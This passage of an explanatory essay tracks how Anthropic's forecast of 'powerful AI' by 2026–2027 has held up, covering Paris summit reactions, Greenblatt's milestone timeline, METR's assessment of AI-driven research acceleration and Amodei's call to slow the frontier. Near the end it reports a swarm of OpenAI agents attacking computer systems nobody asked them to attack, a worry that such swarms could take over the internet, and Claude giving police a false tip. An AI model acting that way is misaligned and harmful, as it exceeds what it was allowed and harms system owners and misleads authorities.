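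Ó hÉigeartaigh shared the disappointment but disagreed with Anthropic's remedy. Anthropic wanted the next summit to address both security and economic disruption. He thought that combining such issues would set their advocates against each other and weaken the results. He preferred a separate, narrower process on the security of the most advanced models, which the United States might find easier to join.

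Some critics of the declaration did not rely on Amodei's forecast. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute complained that the declaration did too little about existing harms and poorer countries' lack of access to computing power. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique said that so many countries could agree only on platitudes. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green used Amodei's phrase "missed opportunity" in the title of *The Paris AI Summit: A Missed Opportunity for Global AI Governance*, but welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats.

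Vance argued for the summit's new direction, saying that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off and that established companies often ask for safety rules because the rules protect them. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, praised him for no longer treating AI as inherently a safety issue. DW reported that Macron also wanted less red tape but thought some regulation was necessary for people to trust AI.

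In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) gave the most careful defence of the summit's shift away from extinction risk. He considered extinction a speculative fear that distracted from real dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. He thought the United States and Britain missed an opportunity to confirm the shift when they refused to sign the statement. He still wanted public institutes to keep testing advanced models, and he approved of the British institute's new agreement with Anthropic. He disagreed with Amodei much more about loss of control than about testing.

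Amodei became blunter after the summit. At the end of February, he told the Hard Fork podcast that public officials and company leaders should be careful what they say, because people would look back in 2026 and 2027. Reece (2025) quotes him as adding that "some people are going to look like fools". Those years were the early end of his predicted range, and in the Paris statement he was nearly certain only about the later date, 2030.

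Vance rejected part of the forecast when he told the summit that AI would "never replace human beings", but he offered no argument about dates. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against the forecast on the Big Technology Podcast in March. He called the country of geniuses "complete BS" and said that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models, because people think in mental representations and not in language. If he is right, the forecast fails however much computing power companies buy. But Amodei was also counting on reinforcement learning, so an objection to scale alone does not fully answer him. LeCun later made a weaker claim that is compatible with Anthropic's Paris forecast. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that there would be no country of geniuses "next year".

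## How the forecast has held up to December 2026

### A test for "early 2027"

The narrowest date Anthropic gave in 2025 was "late 2026 or early 2027", but it gave no test for whether the prediction had come true. Ryan Greenblatt proposed one in his November 2025 analysis for Redwood Research. He would call the prediction clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not take over any of the work he thought the definition covered, which was AI research, remote science and remote white-collar jobs. The deadline is generous, since he took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year. Anthropic's wording ranged from "could" to "we expect", and he assumed it meant a chance of about 50%.

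Greenblatt also wanted evidence before July 2027, but the only interim predictions he could find were about programming. Amodei had said in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Greenblatt thought the 90% prediction had not come true on time, though he called the situation complicated.

He therefore worked out for himself what 2026 would have to look like. He started from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. He thought AI in October 2025 was about as advanced as the scenario had projected for June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months from that point to reach powerful AI. Anthropic's date left only 17 months, so he compressed the remaining events into about 60% of the time.

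| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | 1.5 hours of human work |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3x | two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5x | many months |
| December 2026 | full automation | virtually all |

A 5x speed-up means that AI helps the company as much as if every research engineer could think, type and talk five times faster. On this timeline, AI would automate the rest of AI research in February 2027, and powerful AI would follow in March.

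Greenblatt gave that outcome a probability of about 6%, mainly because of a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. The trend implied about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and Greenblatt guessed that the figure for real work inside an AI company would be half that. His timeline for reaching the outcome required much longer tasks, growing from one working day to ten between March and June alone, which means doubling in less than a month.

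His other doubts were that breakthroughs big enough to break such a trend seemed to happen about once a decade, and that making engineers ten times faster might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. He also thought powerful AI might be another one to four years away even after AI had automated engineering. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row of the table, with engineers working 1.75 times as fast and AI completing tasks of nearly a day.

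### What happened to the milestones

Greenblatt began to revise his view within months. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. AI could by then often do large programming jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas. His timeline had placed a similar task, rebuilding a whole compiler from scratch, in October or November, so on such jobs AI was about six months ahead of a schedule he had thought very unlikely.

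How much AI has sped up engineers is harder to judge because most of the figures come from Anthropic. In April, Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, had "actually" made the company's employees four times more productive. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but that AI could not yet develop its own successor without people.

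Thomas Kwa of METR argued that an eightfold increase in code probably increases research output by less than eightfold, though some of his colleagues disagree. If half of a researcher's work isn't coding and AI can't speed it up, even instant code would only double the researcher's output. A study listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that, outside the AI companies, coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

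Better evidence came on 5 November from METR, which Anthropic had let examine its internal data for about 11 weeks and interview roughly 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

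The estimate is uncertain, however. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

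Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the staff. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the reasons. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's abilities depend on both its computing power and its algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that these matter about equally:

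pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power is unchanged, labour has to grow by the square of the gain, so a two- to threefold gain requires roughly four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised this to about ten times because faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

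Cotra's figure of ten times is double Greenblatt's September milestone, though it covers all research labour and his covers only engineering. Greenblatt's rule of thumb, that engineers working ten times faster might speed up AI progress by about 70%, gives a similar answer, because the AI Futures Project estimated AI's contribution to the acceleration METR found at 1.7 times. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic was ahead of the timeline on this measure in autumn 2026.

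If a lower estimate is correct, and the true acceleration is 1.4 times with AI accounting for 80% of it, AI's contribution is about 1.3 times. Greenblatt would then have been nearly right, since he had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The December milestone, full automation of research engineering, appears to be unmet. In its IPO filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace. Cotra thinks the company has already passed that threshold, but doubling the pace is far short of full automation. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to full automation at the end of that year.

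Forecasters who had found Amodei's dates too early moved towards them. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) still gave mid-2028 as Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. After METR's assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That standard is close to powerful AI, and the estimate is far above Greenblatt's 6%, though its deadline is several months later. The group's model had been badly wrong, giving less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November, and the new forecasts rest heavily on one redacted assessment.

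### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos in 2026

Amodei had described this feedback loop in January 2026, when he returned to Davos for a public discussion with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded him that he had said in Paris a year earlier, in her paraphrase, that by 2026 or 2027 there would be a model that could do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. He answered that he didn't think this would "turn out to be that far off", according to the World Economic Forum transcript.

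Amodei expected models that were good at coding and AI research to help produce the next generation of models, which would do the same work faster. Some of Anthropic's engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most, perhaps all, of a software engineer's job from start to finish. But he said AI could not speed up some parts of this process, such as chip manufacturing and the time it takes to train a model. He could easily imagine the whole process taking a few years and found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

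Hassabis kept to his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He argued that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because the output can be verified, while a chemist may have to make and test a compound to learn whether a prediction was right. He also thought that coming up with a question or theory was much harder than solving an existing conjecture, and that AI might still lack one or two ingredients for it. He was also unsure whether the self-improvement loop could close without a human in it.

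Amodei gave timelines again in two essays that year. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, also from January, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as "1–2 years" away. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, he used the phrase "a year or two".

| Statement | Words | Forecast window |
|---|---|---|
| Davos interviews, January 2025 | "two or three years" | January 2027 to January 2028 |
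| Paris statement, February 2025 | "possibly by 2026 or 2027" | up to the end of 2027, with 2030 as the outer limit |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | "1–2 years" | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | "a year or two" | June 2027 to June 2028 |

Amodei's forecast window did not move in the first year, and by June 2026 it had moved five months. A forecaster who always expects powerful AI in two to three years would have moved it seventeen months over the same period. Five months is also less than the rounding in a phrase like "a year or two", so Amodei may not have changed his mind. The statements that included 2026 have fared worse, because nearly all of that year has passed. The essay on DeepSeek called 2026–2027 "most likely", and that forecast now depends almost entirely on 2027.

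### The models of late 2026 against the definition

Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, which AI can now do. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026).

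In mathematics, the comparison with a Nobel Prize winner no longer looks exaggerated. But the Riemann hypothesis was an existing conjecture, and a computer could check the proof, so this is the kind of work Hassabis expected AI to master first. The proof is weaker evidence of how well AI can do biology or write novels.

Research judgement is a better test of Hassabis's doubts, and models are still weaker at it than at coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing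 a useful evaluation means finding something worth measuring, which is close to the ability Hassabis had thought might still be missing. The same update found that models were still improving fast on tasks whose results can be checked automatically.

Powerful AI must also work alone for days or weeks, which requires reliability. An Anthropic report that AI Forecast Ledger listed in October describes how Claude gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. Even rare mistakes add up over a long job. If a job has 20 steps, the model gets each right 97% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it succeeds only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). Real agents can often notice and repair mistakes, so this estimate is too pessimistic for work that is easy to check.

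The study of coding agents suggests that human review still limits AI's economic effects, at least in software. We would expect this if no "country of geniuses" were yet at work, but it is poor evidence about when one will arrive, because companies take time to reorganise around a new technology and the most capable models are not on sale. None of these results concern physical work, which the Davos phrase "almost everything" would include.

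### A forecaster who wants to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to delay the event he had forecast. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

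His plan starts with giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to immediately. He then wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

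In a sequel on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had already delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models' abilities. Amodei still called a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". In January 2025 he had told Joanna Stern that, without a lead over China, an American company could not slow down for even three months.

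This makes the forecast harder to score. If powerful AI has not arrived by the middle of 2028, Amodei could say that he was right about the technology and that the industry took his advice. That excuse would be fair only to the extent that the industry had slowed down, and so far a slowdown could explain very little. A six-week delay at one company moves the date by six weeks at most. It may not move the date at all, because the forecast is about AI in general and, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's delay also came when, on METR's central estimate, the company was progressing at twice the earlier pace.

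A coordinated slowdown would matter much more. Adding the one to two years he has described to his June window gives mid-2028 to mid-2030, which is still within the 2030 limit that Anthropic called almost certain in Paris. A slowdown of that length would therefore not excuse missing the limit.

Outsiders may also have trouble telling whether the predicted event has happened. Greenblatt warned in 2025 that a company might keep its most powerful AI to itself, which would delay public confirmation. The redactions in METR's assessment are an early example of this problem. Evaluators inside the companies would help if they were free to publish what they find.
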